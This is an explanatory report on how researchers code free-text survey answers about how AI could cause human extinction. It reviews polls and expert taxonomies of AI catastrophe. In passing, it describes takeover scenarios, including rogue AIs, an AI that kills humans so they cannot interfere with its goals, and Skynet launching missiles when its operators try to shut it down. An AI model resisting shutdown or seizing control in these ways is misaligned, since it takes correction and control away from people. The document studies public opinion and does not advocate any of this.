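# Coding open-ended survey answers about how AI could cause human extinction

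## What polls on AI and extinction ask, and what free-text answers add

Since 2023, pollsters have regularly asked the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. Most of these polls offer a short list of answers and produce percentages, such as the share of people who think extinction is likely or who are concerned about it. In a smaller body of research, people describe in their own words what they think could happen. Researchers then sort the answers into categories and count them, which is called coding. Coded answers are the main evidence of what people have in mind when they say that AI could end humanity.

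Ordinary polls report large percentages. In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked Americans how likely each of five predictions about AI was to "come true at some point in the future", and 53% said "AI will destroy humanity" was very or somewhat likely. The magazine The Argument got a much lower figure the following summer. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. In September 2026, Politico published a poll by the London firm Public First. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk.

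| Poll | Who answered, and when | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | 1,770 US adults, 23–27 October 2025 | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" will come true at some point | 20% very likely, 34% somewhat likely (53% together, after rounding) |
| The Argument, as Jain paraphrases it | 3,008 registered US voters, 29 May–3 June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
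| Politico/Public First, as reported in The Express Tribune | 2,064 US adults, 13–15 September 2026 | How big the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |

Someone whose belief stayed the same all year could be counted in this table's 63% but not in its 53% or 27%, so the figures shouldn't be read as a fall and a recovery. A person who puts the chance that AI will ever destroy humanity at one in ten would probably pick "not very likely" on Yahoo's scale and join the 47% on the unlikely side. The same person would hardly tell The Argument that extinction is likely. But most people would consider a one-in-ten chance of losing everyone at least a moderate risk, so in Politico's poll this person would be among the 63%.

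The scales also differ in how they treat undecided people. Yahoo's published results have no "not sure" column, so every undecided person is counted on one side or the other. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that 22% in the Politico poll saw a very small risk or none, which leaves about 15% in neither camp. "Terrified" is a strong word for people whose most common answer was "moderate". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) uses "fear" for the same result, and only The Express Tribune's "see risk" stays close to what people answered.

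Pollsters also often ask about concern, which is a different measure from likelihood because people can be concerned about something they think is improbable. YouGov asked about it in April 2023 and August 2025. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival".

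Better wording would make these figures easier to compare, but it would not reveal what respondents were picturing. The Yahoo/YouGov results hint at how much that matters. In the same list of predictions, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. Those figures add up to 114%, so at least about 14% of the sample must have called both predictions likely. We can't tell from the ticked answers whether these people were thinking of humans using AI as a weapon, were thinking of a dumb system making a terrible mistake, or simply never compared the two predictions.

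One reader of that poll, Jerry Hildenbrand, wrote in his Android Central column *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) that he would have answered mostly as the majority did. He doubts there will be killer robots, but he expects scammers and people with agendas to flood the world with convincing fabrications until society turns into a "dystopian nightmare". Most of that could happen without anyone dying. If he is at all typical, some of the 53% have something other than extinction in mind.

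Pollsters sometimes use a further multiple-choice question to learn what respondents have in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, reports that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible, because a person can worry about both and still have to pick one when a poll asks which worries them more. Both results concern who does the harm and leave open the mechanism, meaning how people would die.

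The Argument's poll raises a similar puzzle. 27% of its voters thought extinction likely, but 25% thought so without naming AI as one of their two top issues. Only about 2% did both, and only 6% of all voters named AI. Jain suggests that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. That may well be right. Some people may also tick "likely" without having in mind any particular way it could happen, and a text box next to the question would have given some idea of how many.

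### From text box to percentage

Respondents answer a closed question by choosing from options the researcher wrote. All the poll results above come from closed questions. Respondents answer an open-ended question in their own words, without being shown any options.

Survey results are stored in a spreadsheet with a row for each person and a column for each question. For a closed question, the cells hold numbers, such as 1 for "very likely" and 4 for "not likely at all", which a computer can total. The cells for an open-ended question hold whatever people typed, which may be a word, a paragraph, a joke or nothing. Someone has to read these answers and convert them into numbers before anyone can calculate percentages.

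The translation follows a coding scheme, a written list of categories with the rules for what goes into each. Suppose, to invent a case, that researchers ask 1,000 people: "If AI did cause human extinction, how do you think it would happen?" The person in row 412 types:

> it would get into the army computers and set off the nukes or just decide it doesnt need us

The scheme's category for nuclear weapons covers any answer in which they kill people, whoever launches them, so the coder (the person reading the answers) enters a 1 in a new column headed "nuclear weapons". The second half of the answer is harder to code, because an AI that "doesnt need us" has a motive, but the answer doesn't say how anyone dies. The scheme has a category for an AI that turns on people by unstated means, but only for answers that contain nothing more specific. The coder therefore enters a 0 there, and half of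 what the respondent in row 412 wrote is lost from the data. Researchers with a separate column for motives would have kept it.

After a few days the coder has finished all 1,000 rows. Ninety have a 1 under nuclear weapons, and another 250 are blank, "don't know" or unintelligible. The researchers can correctly report either that 9% of the sample mentioned nuclear weapons or that 12% of those with a usable answer did. (In practice they would also weight the rows so that the sample resembles the population, counting some people as slightly more than one and others as slightly less.) A newspaper might then print that 12% of people think AI will kill us all with nuclear weapons. That would misrepresent answers like the one in row 412. The question began with "if", so it didn't ask whether AI would cause extinction, and the respondent used "or" to give nuclear weapons as only one possibility.

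Published polls contain examples of the same process. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), the largest group of answers to an open-ended question about a news event, 34%, is labeled "Outrage and disgust". Another 13% are labeled as not having heard of the event. The first label is the pollster's summary, and an answer could be coded under it without containing either word. The same poll also shows how far answers can stray from the question. Slingshot told respondents that the AI company Anthropic had refused certain military uses of its technology and that its rival OpenAI had signed a deal instead, then asked what they thought about AI in war. One person replied, "OpenAI are traitors to humanity and Anthropic should get a medal." This is a judgment of two companies, so a coder who has to file it under a view of AI in war must guess.

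A text box alone does not make a question open-ended. In AI Impacts' set of small polls, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, people gave the likelihood of an AI disaster in a text box, on a slider or with buttons showing ranges. A typed "20%" is already a number and needs no coding. Later in the same survey, people read an argument about AI risk and then answered "What did you think of this argument?" This question is open-ended, and its answers are of little use for counting until someone codes them.

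With a closed question, everyone considers the same options, including ones they had never thought of, but the researcher learns nothing about ideas missing from the list. People can bring up anything in response to an open-ended question, but they have to think of it on the spot and bother to type it. If 9% mention nuclear weapons, the other 91% may still consider them a possible cause.

### Cause, how and reason questions

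Open-ended questions about AI and the end of humanity come in three sorts, and writers who quote the results often run them together.

A cause question is about what could make humanity extinct, with AI as one possible answer among many. An example is "What do you think is most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years?", and a typical answer might be just "AI". In a how question, the researcher assumes that AI is the cause and asks what steps would lead to extinction, as in the invented survey above. Someone might write "it designs a virus we can't cure". A reason question is about why a person is worried about AI, or why they agree or disagree with a claim about it. A person might answer "Why are you worried about AI?" with "the companies building it only care about money".

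The same person could give all three example answers, but no one could infer any of them from the other two. Someone who names "AI" as a cause might have any story about viruses, weapons or famine in mind. An answer that names one of those also doesn't show whether the person expects AI to be behind it, which distorts the counts. Someone who expects a malfunctioning AI to start a nuclear war may answer a cause question with "nuclear war". The coder files that under nuclear war, so the AI count leaves out a person who believes AI could end humanity. The share who name AI as a cause is therefore a poor guide to how many people could describe AI causing extinction, and it may be too high or too low.

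People's reasons for worrying about AI don't necessarily explain how it could cause extinction, but they are easy to mistake for explanations because they are often longer and more heartfelt than answers about how. "It's getting smarter than us" explains why an AI might win a conflict with humanity, but not what the AI would do. Other reasons, such as distrust of the companies or fear for one's job, need not involve anyone dying. Reasons are still useful for understanding opinion and predicting which policies people will support. They can also change while the total level of concern stays the same. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. The conservative figure has barely moved, but only a question about reasons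 could show whether conservatives still worry for the reasons they had in 2023.

Asking how AI could cause human extinction takes the extinction for granted, so a respondent who thinks the idea absurd can still describe a scenario, perhaps one from a film. Researchers who want to know what people believe, rather than what they can imagine, also need to ask how likely respondents think extinction is, and should report the scenarios of believers and sceptics separately.

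### "Extinction" and "catastrophe"

Extinction means that no human beings are left. Catastrophe can mean anything from a collapsed banking system to the death of billions, and pollsters use many phrases between the two. More people will agree to the milder ones. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, reported that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if developed without proper safeguards. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll of the same month, 20% thought it very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Some of that gap surely comes from asking about harm rather than destruction, and some must come from the condition about safeguards, which prompts people to imagine the worst case. To separate the two effects, a pollster would need a split-ballot experiment, in which random halves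 of one sample get versions of the question that differ in a single phrase.

Other questions also cover outcomes short of extinction. Gizmodo reported a May 2023 poll of 4,415 adults in which 61% thought AI could threaten civilization, which people could lose and still survive. AI Impacts asked about humanity going extinct or being "substantially disempowered", so someone who expects machines to rule over living people and someone who expects no survivors can give the same percentage.

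The wording of the question matters even more with free text, because it changes what counts as an answer. Suppose someone writes "no jobs, then riots, then the government falls". That is a complete answer to a question about catastrophe, because it gives a sequence of events that ends in disaster. But if the question was about extinction, most of humanity is still alive at the end of the story, and the coder needs a rule for whether it describes extinction.

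## Naming AI as a cause of extinction without being prompted

Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of threats to human survival, has asked Americans the same question five times. Respondents list "three events, in order of probability" that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". The question doesn't mention AI. Anyone who lists AI in any position counts as "aware" of the risk, and everyone else as unaware. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not.

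Each survey has about 300 respondents, all adults who live in the United States and speak fluent English. The group recruits them through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. In the first survey, 7% named AI. The newest result is in the title of the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2026), where "xrisk" is short for existential risk. The group dates this result only as "today", but its mention of a "rogue AI summer" places the survey in the summer of 2026.

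| Survey | Named AI | Change since the previous survey | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 points | 0 to 10 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 points | −2 to 8 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 points | 3 to 15 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | +10 points | 3 to 17 |

The intervals come from the usual formula for random samples, with 300 people in every survey. A share *p* among *n* people has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 2.5 points for the 24% and 2.7 points for the 34%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 3.7 points, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 7.2 points. A measured rise of 10 points is therefore consistent with a true rise of about 3 to 17 points. The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be due to chance, because two samples of this size would differ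 by 3 points or more over a quarter of the time even if opinion hadn't changed that year. The overall rise from 7% to 34% is too large for chance to explain.

The post's full title adds that "the curve is steepening", but the evidence for this is weaker. The share rose 9 points in the 20 months to December 2025 and then 10 points in about eight months. Both increases depend on the December 2025 figure. If the true share that month was 28% and the sample showed 24%, the rise was nearly steady, and a four-point error is within the margin for a sample of 300 people. The Existential Risk Observatory calls this conclusion more speculative because it has data from so few points in time.

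These intervals assume a random sample, but people on Prolific are volunteers. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's first study warned that Prolific's users are "quite liberal and quite educated", and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A constant bias would not affect the trend, but this one may have grown. The gap in concern between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's polls opened only after 2023, so a sample with too many liberals would have changed the figure little then but would make it too high now. The effect is probably modest. YouGov's 2026 figures average about 4 points higher with three liberals for every conservative than with equal numbers, whereas the share naming AI has risen 22 points since April 2023.

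### The effect of a single news item

The first two results in the series come from experiments on news coverage. In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory recruited ten groups of 50 people, some American and some Dutch. Each person listed three possible causes of extinction, read an article or watched a video about the dangers of AI, and then listed three causes again. The researchers counted a person's awareness as raised if AI appeared only on the second list or ranked higher there than on the first. The share of people whose awareness rose ranged from 26% to 64%, depending on the article or video, and averaged 40%.

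In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the experiment with seven groups of 50 Americans. The share of people whose awareness rose ranged from about 30% after news items from Fox News to 52% after one from The Economist. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets are more persuasive. They may be, but with only 50 people per group, the margin of error on the 52% is about plus or minus 14 points, and most of the ranking could be noise. The Observatory also describes the increase from 6.9% to 12.3% in people naming AI before they saw any news item as growth of 178%, but the growth was 78%, since 12.3% is 178% of 6.9%.

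These experiments define "awareness" differently from the main series. They count a person's moving AI from third place to first as a rise in awareness, although the main series would have counted that person as aware from the start. The experiments also had no comparison group that read about another subject. Some participants may have added AI to their second list because they guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

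The experiments still help interpret the 34%. Many people who had left AI off their list added it a few minutes later, after one article or video, presumably because it taught some of them about the risk and reminded others. Months of headlines could have the same effect on people outside the experiments, and the Existential Risk Observatory suspects that media attention and faster progress in AI raised the 2026 figure. If so, the figure could fall again when coverage fades. In its first experiment, the group didn't measure how long the effect lasted, but it cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

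### The British study

Rethink Priorities, a think tank, ran a larger and more careful version in Britain. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked for "three things that you think would be most likely to lead to" human extinction in the next 100 years. The 1,452 respondents, also recruited through Prolific, answered between 31 July and 2 August 2024. The researchers weighted the answers to match British adults on age, gender, ethnicity, region, education and vote in that year's general election, but this can't correct for other ways in which people who take surveys online are unusual.

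The Observatory's headline series gives a figure for AI alone. Elsey and Moss coded every cause that people named, using GPT-4o-mini for a first sort that a person then checked. Their scheme has 18 categories of cause, plus one for other answers and one for nonsense. These are the six for which they discuss results individually:

| Category | What belongs in it | Share of British adults, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
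| Climate change | Global warming and things clearly tied to it, such as rising seas, but not drought, hurricanes or "weather" | 58% |
| Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (WMDs) | Nuclear war, radiation and chemical weapons, but not accidents at power stations | 42% |
| Pandemics | Pandemic viruses and plain "diseases", but not cancer or obesity, and not diseases that people made | 37% |
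| Cosmic events | Asteroids, meteors, solar flares | 25% |
| Natural disasters | Storms, fires, earthquakes and the like, with no mention of the climate | 10% |
| AI | "Robots", "AI" or "artificial intelligence" | 9% |

Technology in general has its own category, so an answer of only "technology" doesn't count as AI in either study. The studies may treat "computers" differently. The Observatory counts the word as AI, but it seems to fit general technology better under the British definitions. War without nuclear weapons also has its own category. When Elsey and Moss combined it with the nuclear category, the total was 75%, ahead of climate change and pollution together at 65%.

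The British figure of 9% comes from the summer of 2024. The American figure has more than doubled since the spring of that year, so the British one is a poor guide to what people in Britain would write today.

The figure may not have been reliable even then. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys*, a summary by a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, lists the Observatory's results for other countries, with 19% for the Netherlands and the United Kingdom next to the 15% for the United States in 2024. Two studies of British opinion in the same year therefore found 19% and 9%. If the Observatory's British sample was about as large as its American ones, the gap is too wide to be due to chance. The weighting, the rule about computers and the wording of the question may each explain some of it. The Observatory invites people to list what "could potentially" cause extinction, while Elsey and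 Moss ask what is "most likely" to. None of these differences looks big enough to double a result. The Observatory says it doesn't find the 34% very meaningful by itself and trusts the trend more, which seems right.

### Whether silence means unawareness

The Observatory's surveys measure how many people name AI, and its titles announce how many are aware of the risk. To get from one to the other, four things must be true:

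1. A person who lists AI has connected AI with human extinction.
2. A person who knows that AI might cause extinction will think of it when a researcher asks for causes.
3. Having thought of it, the person will rank it among the three most probable.
4. Having ranked it there, the person will write it down.

If all four are true, the share of people who name AI equals the share who are aware. If only the first is true, it is a minimum, and the share who are aware could be far larger.

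Joke answers are the main reason to doubt that a mention shows awareness. The Existential Risk Observatory admits that some participants don't take all its questions seriously and that some answers contradict each other. Elsey and Moss excluded five people for repeated nonsense or for leaving the boxes empty, but this kind of check won't catch someone who types "robots" for fun. They paid 30 pence for a survey they expected to take two minutes, so participants had little reason to think hard. Still, someone who jokes about robots wiping out humanity has heard of the idea, and jokes could explain the trend only if they had become several times more common since 2022. A mention is decent evidence that someone has heard of the risk, but not that they believe in it.

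An answer that doesn't mention AI is much harder to interpret. In 2023, YouGov found that 17% of Britons chose AI from a list of threats, and Elsey and Moss offer two guesses about why fewer people wrote it down unprompted. Perhaps extinction from AI doesn't occur to people but seems plausible once they see it as an option. Or perhaps it does occur to them, but they leave it out because it might look silly. The Observatory's rule would wrongly count the second group as unaware of the risk. Embarrassment could also distort the trend. If worrying about AI has become more respectable since 2022, some people who now write "AI" may have had the same worry before but been reluctant to say so.

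The limit of three answers can also affect who counts as aware. Suppose a woman thinks the most likely causes of extinction are, in order, nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and AI. She lists the first three and counts as unaware. A year later she has stopped worrying about pandemics, so she lists AI third and counts as aware, although her opinion of AI has not changed. Fading memories of Covid could have produced some of the Observatory's rise in this way. The shares for pandemics and other causes over the same years would show whether they did, but the group's posts report only the share for AI and offer the data on request.

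The British results may include an example of this. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, which surprised Elsey and Moss because the party hadn't raised the subject in its manifesto. They had no firm explanation, but they noted that Reform voters were much less likely to name climate change, which may have left many of them with room in their answers for another cause. If so, Reform voters wouldn't stand out on a question that had people rate each risk separately.

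A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's December 2025 post, which reported the 24%, made a similar objection, that people may know the claims about AI but consider other dangers more likely. The commenter added that whether someone puts AI in their top three is weak evidence of how big they think the risk is. Someone who considers extinction nearly impossible might list AI first while giving it a one-in-a-million chance, and a pessimist who gives AI a one-in-ten chance might leave it out because three other dangers seem more likely.

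The Observatory agreed with both points but doubted that either had much effect. It replied that most people see human extinction as extremely unlikely, almost absurd, so very few have three other serious extinction worries that could crowd out AI. The British data make this hard to accept as it stands. Of the 1,452 respondents, 1,302 gave exactly three causes, and at least a quarter of the public named each of four causes other than AI. The Observatory could answer that many of these were fillers that people wrote because the form had three spaces. But people could just as easily write AI as a filler, so although this answer would let the Observatory keep reading silence about AI as a lack of concern, it would also make mentions of AI weaker evidence of concern.

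An American poll gives more direct evidence that people can know of the risk and rank it low. In April 2023, in a poll about the risks of AI, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a list that included AI. Only 4% picked AI, against 42% for nuclear war. Picking AI as the single most likely cause is a stricter test than naming it among three, so we can't use the poll to estimate how many people aware of the risk the Observatory misses.

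The Existential Risk Observatory also asks for a probability, but it found that many people "just give a number (sometimes high)", even when they didn't see AI as an extinction risk at all. In its first experiment, for example, before participants had seen any news item, they put the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century at 13.5% on average, though only about one in ten had named AI as a cause. The Observatory therefore prefers the list, but says the two measures have usually moved together.

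Such numbers may well not reflect what participants believed, since people often give a percentage just because someone asks for one. But the Observatory's evidence that these participants didn't see the risk seems to be that they hadn't listed it, and it is disputed whether leaving AI off the list shows that. They may also have thought AI was somewhat dangerous but listed three causes they considered more likely.

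Another commenter on the 24% result thought the Observatory was underrating its success. The commenter argued that if a quarter of the public puts AI among the three most likely causes of extinction, many more must have heard of the danger, so the work of raising awareness is "just about accomplished". The evidence best supports treating the share who name AI as a minimum estimate of how many people are aware of the danger, as this argument does. The trend still shows that more Americans now think of AI when asked about extinction, whether because they have learned of the risk, moved it up their list or become less shy about saying so.

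None of this shows how respondents think AI would cause extinction. Even a list of three causes can leave that unclear, because the British categories include both possible killers (AI and aliens) and ways to die (nuclear weapons, pandemics and famine). Someone who lists "AI, nuclear war, a virus" may be thinking of three separate disasters, or of one AI that uses both the weapons and the virus. The coder marks the same three categories in either case.

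## What counts as a mechanism in an answer

People who hear that AI could cause human extinction often ask "But how?" *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) answers with five short stories of omnicide, meaning the killing of all or almost all humans. In one story, governments are at war with robotics companies. One company secretly develops deadly pathogens, along with a vaccine for its own staff. When a government attacks another robotics company, the company with the pathogens panics and sends out drones to infect people everywhere. It hopes to bargain with the vaccine but fails, and most humans die over the following months.

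A whole causal story like this, from AI to extinction, is a pathway. A coder can split it into four parts and give each its own column:

| Part | What the coder records | In the story |
|---|---|---|
| Starter | Who or what sets things off: AI itself, a person, a state, a company, an accident | A robotics company |
| Reason | Why: malice, a mistaken goal, an order, self-defense | Self-defense |
| Means | What kills people | Disease |
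| Reach | How harm to many people becomes the death of everyone | Drones spread the disease everywhere (though vaccinated staff may survive) |

The mechanism is the third part, the means. An answer contains a mechanism if the respondent names something that would kill people, such as a weapon, a disease or the loss of food. The mechanism doesn't have to be detailed or plausible, because the coder records what people think, not whether they are right.

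Means and reach need separate columns because something can kill billions of people and still leave survivors. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organization, described his team's search for ways AI could kill every human. They concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably live. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of research on possible causes, also found it unclear how plausible nuclear war and pandemics are as causes of full extinction. Since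 specialists find it so hard to show how a threat would reach everyone, it would be unreasonable to require this of someone typing a line into a survey, and an answer can count as having a mechanism without it.

An answer can also say what starts a disaster, why it happens and how far it reaches without giving a mechanism. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides extinction into how a disaster starts, how it grows to a global scale and how it reaches everyone. It lists five possibilities for the last stage: the danger may be everywhere at once, people may carry it with them, someone may hunt down the survivors, or the disaster may ruin the environment people live in or destroy an ability the species needs in the long run. The paper classifies disasters this way, rather than by what does the killing, to find where people could step in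 and stop them. One of its examples is an AI that learns unexpectedly fast and kills humans so that they can't interfere with its objectives. The paper classifies this example at all three stages without saying how the AI kills anyone.

### Three levels

With the four parts in separate columns, a coder can place each answer at one of three levels:

- **No pathway.** The respondent adds none of the four parts to what the question already stated. Bare assertions, which say only that AI would take over or kill us, belong here.
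- **Partial pathway.** The respondent adds at least one part, but not the means.
- **Pathway with a means.** The respondent names something that would kill people, whether or not the other parts are there.

The question already assumes that AI could cause human extinction, so the answer "AI would kill us all" repeats the premise without giving a mechanism. Blanks, jokes and "don't know" need a separate code, or the first level would mix non-answers with vague answers.

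Seven invented answers show how the levels work. They all answer the question from the earlier invented survey, "If AI did cause human extinction, how do you think it would happen?"

The answer **"someone uses it to make a virus"** has a starter (a person) and a means (disease). Coders could disagree about the reason, since one might picture a terrorist and enter malice while another might picture a scientist who makes a virus for research and lets it escape. The coder should leave the reason blank unless the respondent gives one. "Virus" could also mean a computer virus. Because the question is about people dying, the scheme can treat it as a disease unless the respondent mentions computers or hacking, but the coder should flag this as a guess.

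**"it starts a nuclear war"** also has a starter (AI itself) and a means (nuclear weapons). The respondent doesn't say whether the AI attacks on purpose or malfunctions, so the reason stays blank again. It is harder to tell what kills people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe two nuclear wars that end in extinction. In one, a false alarm leads to a nuclear winter that people can't survive. In the other, civilization never recovers, and a later disaster that an advanced society could have avoided kills the survivors. A coder who thinks this through might enter "hunger" or "other disaster", but the rule is to record the means the respondent names, which here is nuclear weapons.

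**"no jobs, so people starve"** gives only a means, the loss of food. Companies don't count as the starter, even though employers would be the ones replacing workers, because the respondent didn't mention them. The coder can accept the means and leave the reach blank, because the question already states that everyone dies. The respondent doesn't have to explain why the people who own the machines would starve too. The answer is also less naive than it looks, because it resembles a shorter version of Critch and Tsimerman's story of an unintentional omnicide, in which robots outcompete humans for work, solar panels replace crops on farmland because they earn more, and most of the remaining humans starve.

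**"we forget how to do anything"** is a partial pathway. It has a starter, people in general, who let their skills go, but no cause of death. One coder would stop there, while another would reason that people who can't farm or treat an infection would soon die. Coders must never supply a cause of death themselves, because if they did so whenever they could think of one, nearly every answer would end up with a mechanism.

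The answer **"robots take over"** stays at "no pathway" because it doesn't explain how people die; they can live under a government of robots. It only names AI as the origin of the extinction, which the question had already done. A coder might accept the takeover as a means because it looks like an event.

The answer "it gets smarter than us" contains none of the four parts. Some coders would enter it as a reason because it sounds like a reply to "why?" The scheme can settle this by defining a reason as something the starter wants, fears or has orders to do. Being smarter might make an AI able to kill everyone, but that is different from wanting to. The respondent in row 412 did give a reason, writing that the AI might "just decide it doesnt need us", and those words alone would make a partial pathway.

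Coding an answer as "no pathway" is harsh when the answer shows some thought. A good scheme would have an extra column for conditions, which are circumstances that make extinction easier to bring about but don't themselves kill anyone. Greater intelligence and a takeover are both conditions. The column wouldn't affect the level, but it would distinguish these answers from ones like "AI would kill us all".

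The seventh answer is **"Skynet"**, and the dispute over it applies to every answer that consists of a film reference.

### Whether a coder may fill in the plot

In the film *Terminator 2*, Skynet is an American military AI that becomes self-aware. When its operators try to switch it off, it fires nuclear missiles at Russia so that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home. Machines then hunt the survivors. A coder who knows the film could fill in all four columns for an answer consisting only of the word "Skynet".

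There is some reason to code the answer "Skynet" as nuclear war, based on the films' plot. The respondent chose this name over many others, probably expected the reader to know it, and may have seen no point in retelling a famous story. But many people use "Skynet" to mean any AI that turns on its makers, and may not remember the missiles. Humans also survive and fight back in the films, so a coder who followed the plot closely would have to conclude that the respondent hadn't answered the question about extinction.

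Experts also use film references loosely. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a future in which people hand over so much work to AI that they lose their skills and depend on it completely, and compares this to the film *WALL-E*. The comparison is only about the dependence. In the film, humans have also buried the Earth in garbage and left on a spaceship, and a coder who included those details would record a mechanism that the paper doesn't propose.

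When an answer refers to a film, the safest rule is to record the film's title in its own column and otherwise code only what the name refers to. Skynet is an AI, so for the answer "Skynet", coders enter AI itself as the starter and "no pathway" as the level. "Skynet launches the nukes" includes a means because the respondent stated one. The separate column also lets researchers report how much the share of answers with a mechanism would rise if coders filled in mechanisms from the plots.

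### Whether "loss of control" is a mechanism

"We lose control of it" is a harder case, because experts often use the phrase and it sounds like an explanation. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two official definitions, neither of which requires anyone to die. The code of practice for the European Union's AI law defines loss of control as risks from humans no longer being able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* defines it as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

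Other experts use "loss of control" for much milder or much worse things. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people can lose some control to AI that is far below superhuman intelligence, and this has long been possible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found no agreed definition and proposed three degrees. The mildest covers harm that is fairly easy to contain, and the most severe covers events that are as bad and as permanent as possible, such as human extinction. In the most severe degree, "loss of control" names the outcome, so it can't also explain how the outcome came about. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, treated it as a cause, asking AI researchers how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause extinction or similarly permanent and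 severe disempowerment.

In all of these uses, "loss of control" doesn't specify what kills people. Losing control of a car, similarly, explains a death only if the car then hits something. Hendrycks and colleagues describe out-of-control AIs that threaten humanity with biological weapons, but also humans who hand over power so gradually that there is no struggle. A coder can't tell which of these a respondent has in mind, so loss of control belongs in the conditions column.

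The answer "we lose control of it" contains no mechanism, and the coder should record that. But the person who wrote it may believe that an AI much cleverer than we are would find some way to kill us, and that it hardly matters which. Similarly, a beginner playing a chess champion can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. This view is coherent, and people who hold it may have thought harder about the subject than people who write "nukes". Researchers therefore shouldn't describe everyone who gives no mechanism as confused or as having no idea why AI might be dangerous.

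### Two expert taxonomies as coding schemes

Researchers could borrow a coding scheme from experts instead of writing their own. Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy is an obvious candidate, since they made it to answer the "but how?" question. They class an omnicide as unintentional if nobody intended to kill, and otherwise sort it by whether the intention belonged to a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. A story that fits several categories goes into the earliest one in that order. An intention to kill only some people is enough to make the whole omnicide intentional, as in murder law, where a killer who hits bystanders is also guilty of murdering them.

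Hendrycks and colleagues sort AI catastrophes into four groups by cause. "Malicious use" means using AI to do harm on purpose. In an "AI race", competition pushes companies or countries into using unsafe AI or giving AI control. "Organizational risks" are accidents at the organizations that build and run AI. "Rogue AIs" are systems that humans fail to control because they are more intelligent than humans.

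The seven invented answers come out like this:

| Invented answer | Level | Critch and Tsimerman | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "someone uses it to make a virus" | With a means | Individual, if the coder assumes malice; otherwise unintentional | Malicious use, on the same assumption |
| "it starts a nuclear war" | With a means | Probably state | AI race or rogue AI |
| "no jobs, so people starve" | With a means | Unintentional | AI race |
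| "we forget how to do anything" | Partial | No clear place | AI race |
| "robots take over" | None | Unintentional or AI | Rogue AI or AI race |
| "it gets smarter than us" | None | No basis for choosing | Rogue AI |
| "Skynet" | None | AI, if the coder knows the films | Rogue AI, or AI race if the coder fills in the plot |

Critch and Tsimerman's rule of choosing the earliest category that fits works well for finished stories, whose writers know what everyone intended, but it goes wrong with short answers. "It gets smarter than us" fits all five categories, so the rule puts it in the first and counts the respondent as expecting an unintentional omnicide. "Robots take over" goes in the first category too. If many answers are this vague, the figure for "unintentional" will mostly measure how common vague answers are.

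The same rule changes the meaning of "it starts a nuclear war". The respondent blamed AI, but states that fire back intend to kill, and states come before AI in the order. A coder could easily count the answer as an omnicide by states, although the respondent never mentioned states. "We forget how to do anything" is hard to code for a different reason. Critch and Tsimerman cover only outcomes in which most or all people are killed, and they deliberately leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. If the respondent pictures a helpless humanity that slowly dwindles, the taxonomy has no category for the answer, and the coder can use "unintentional" only by assuming that people are killed.

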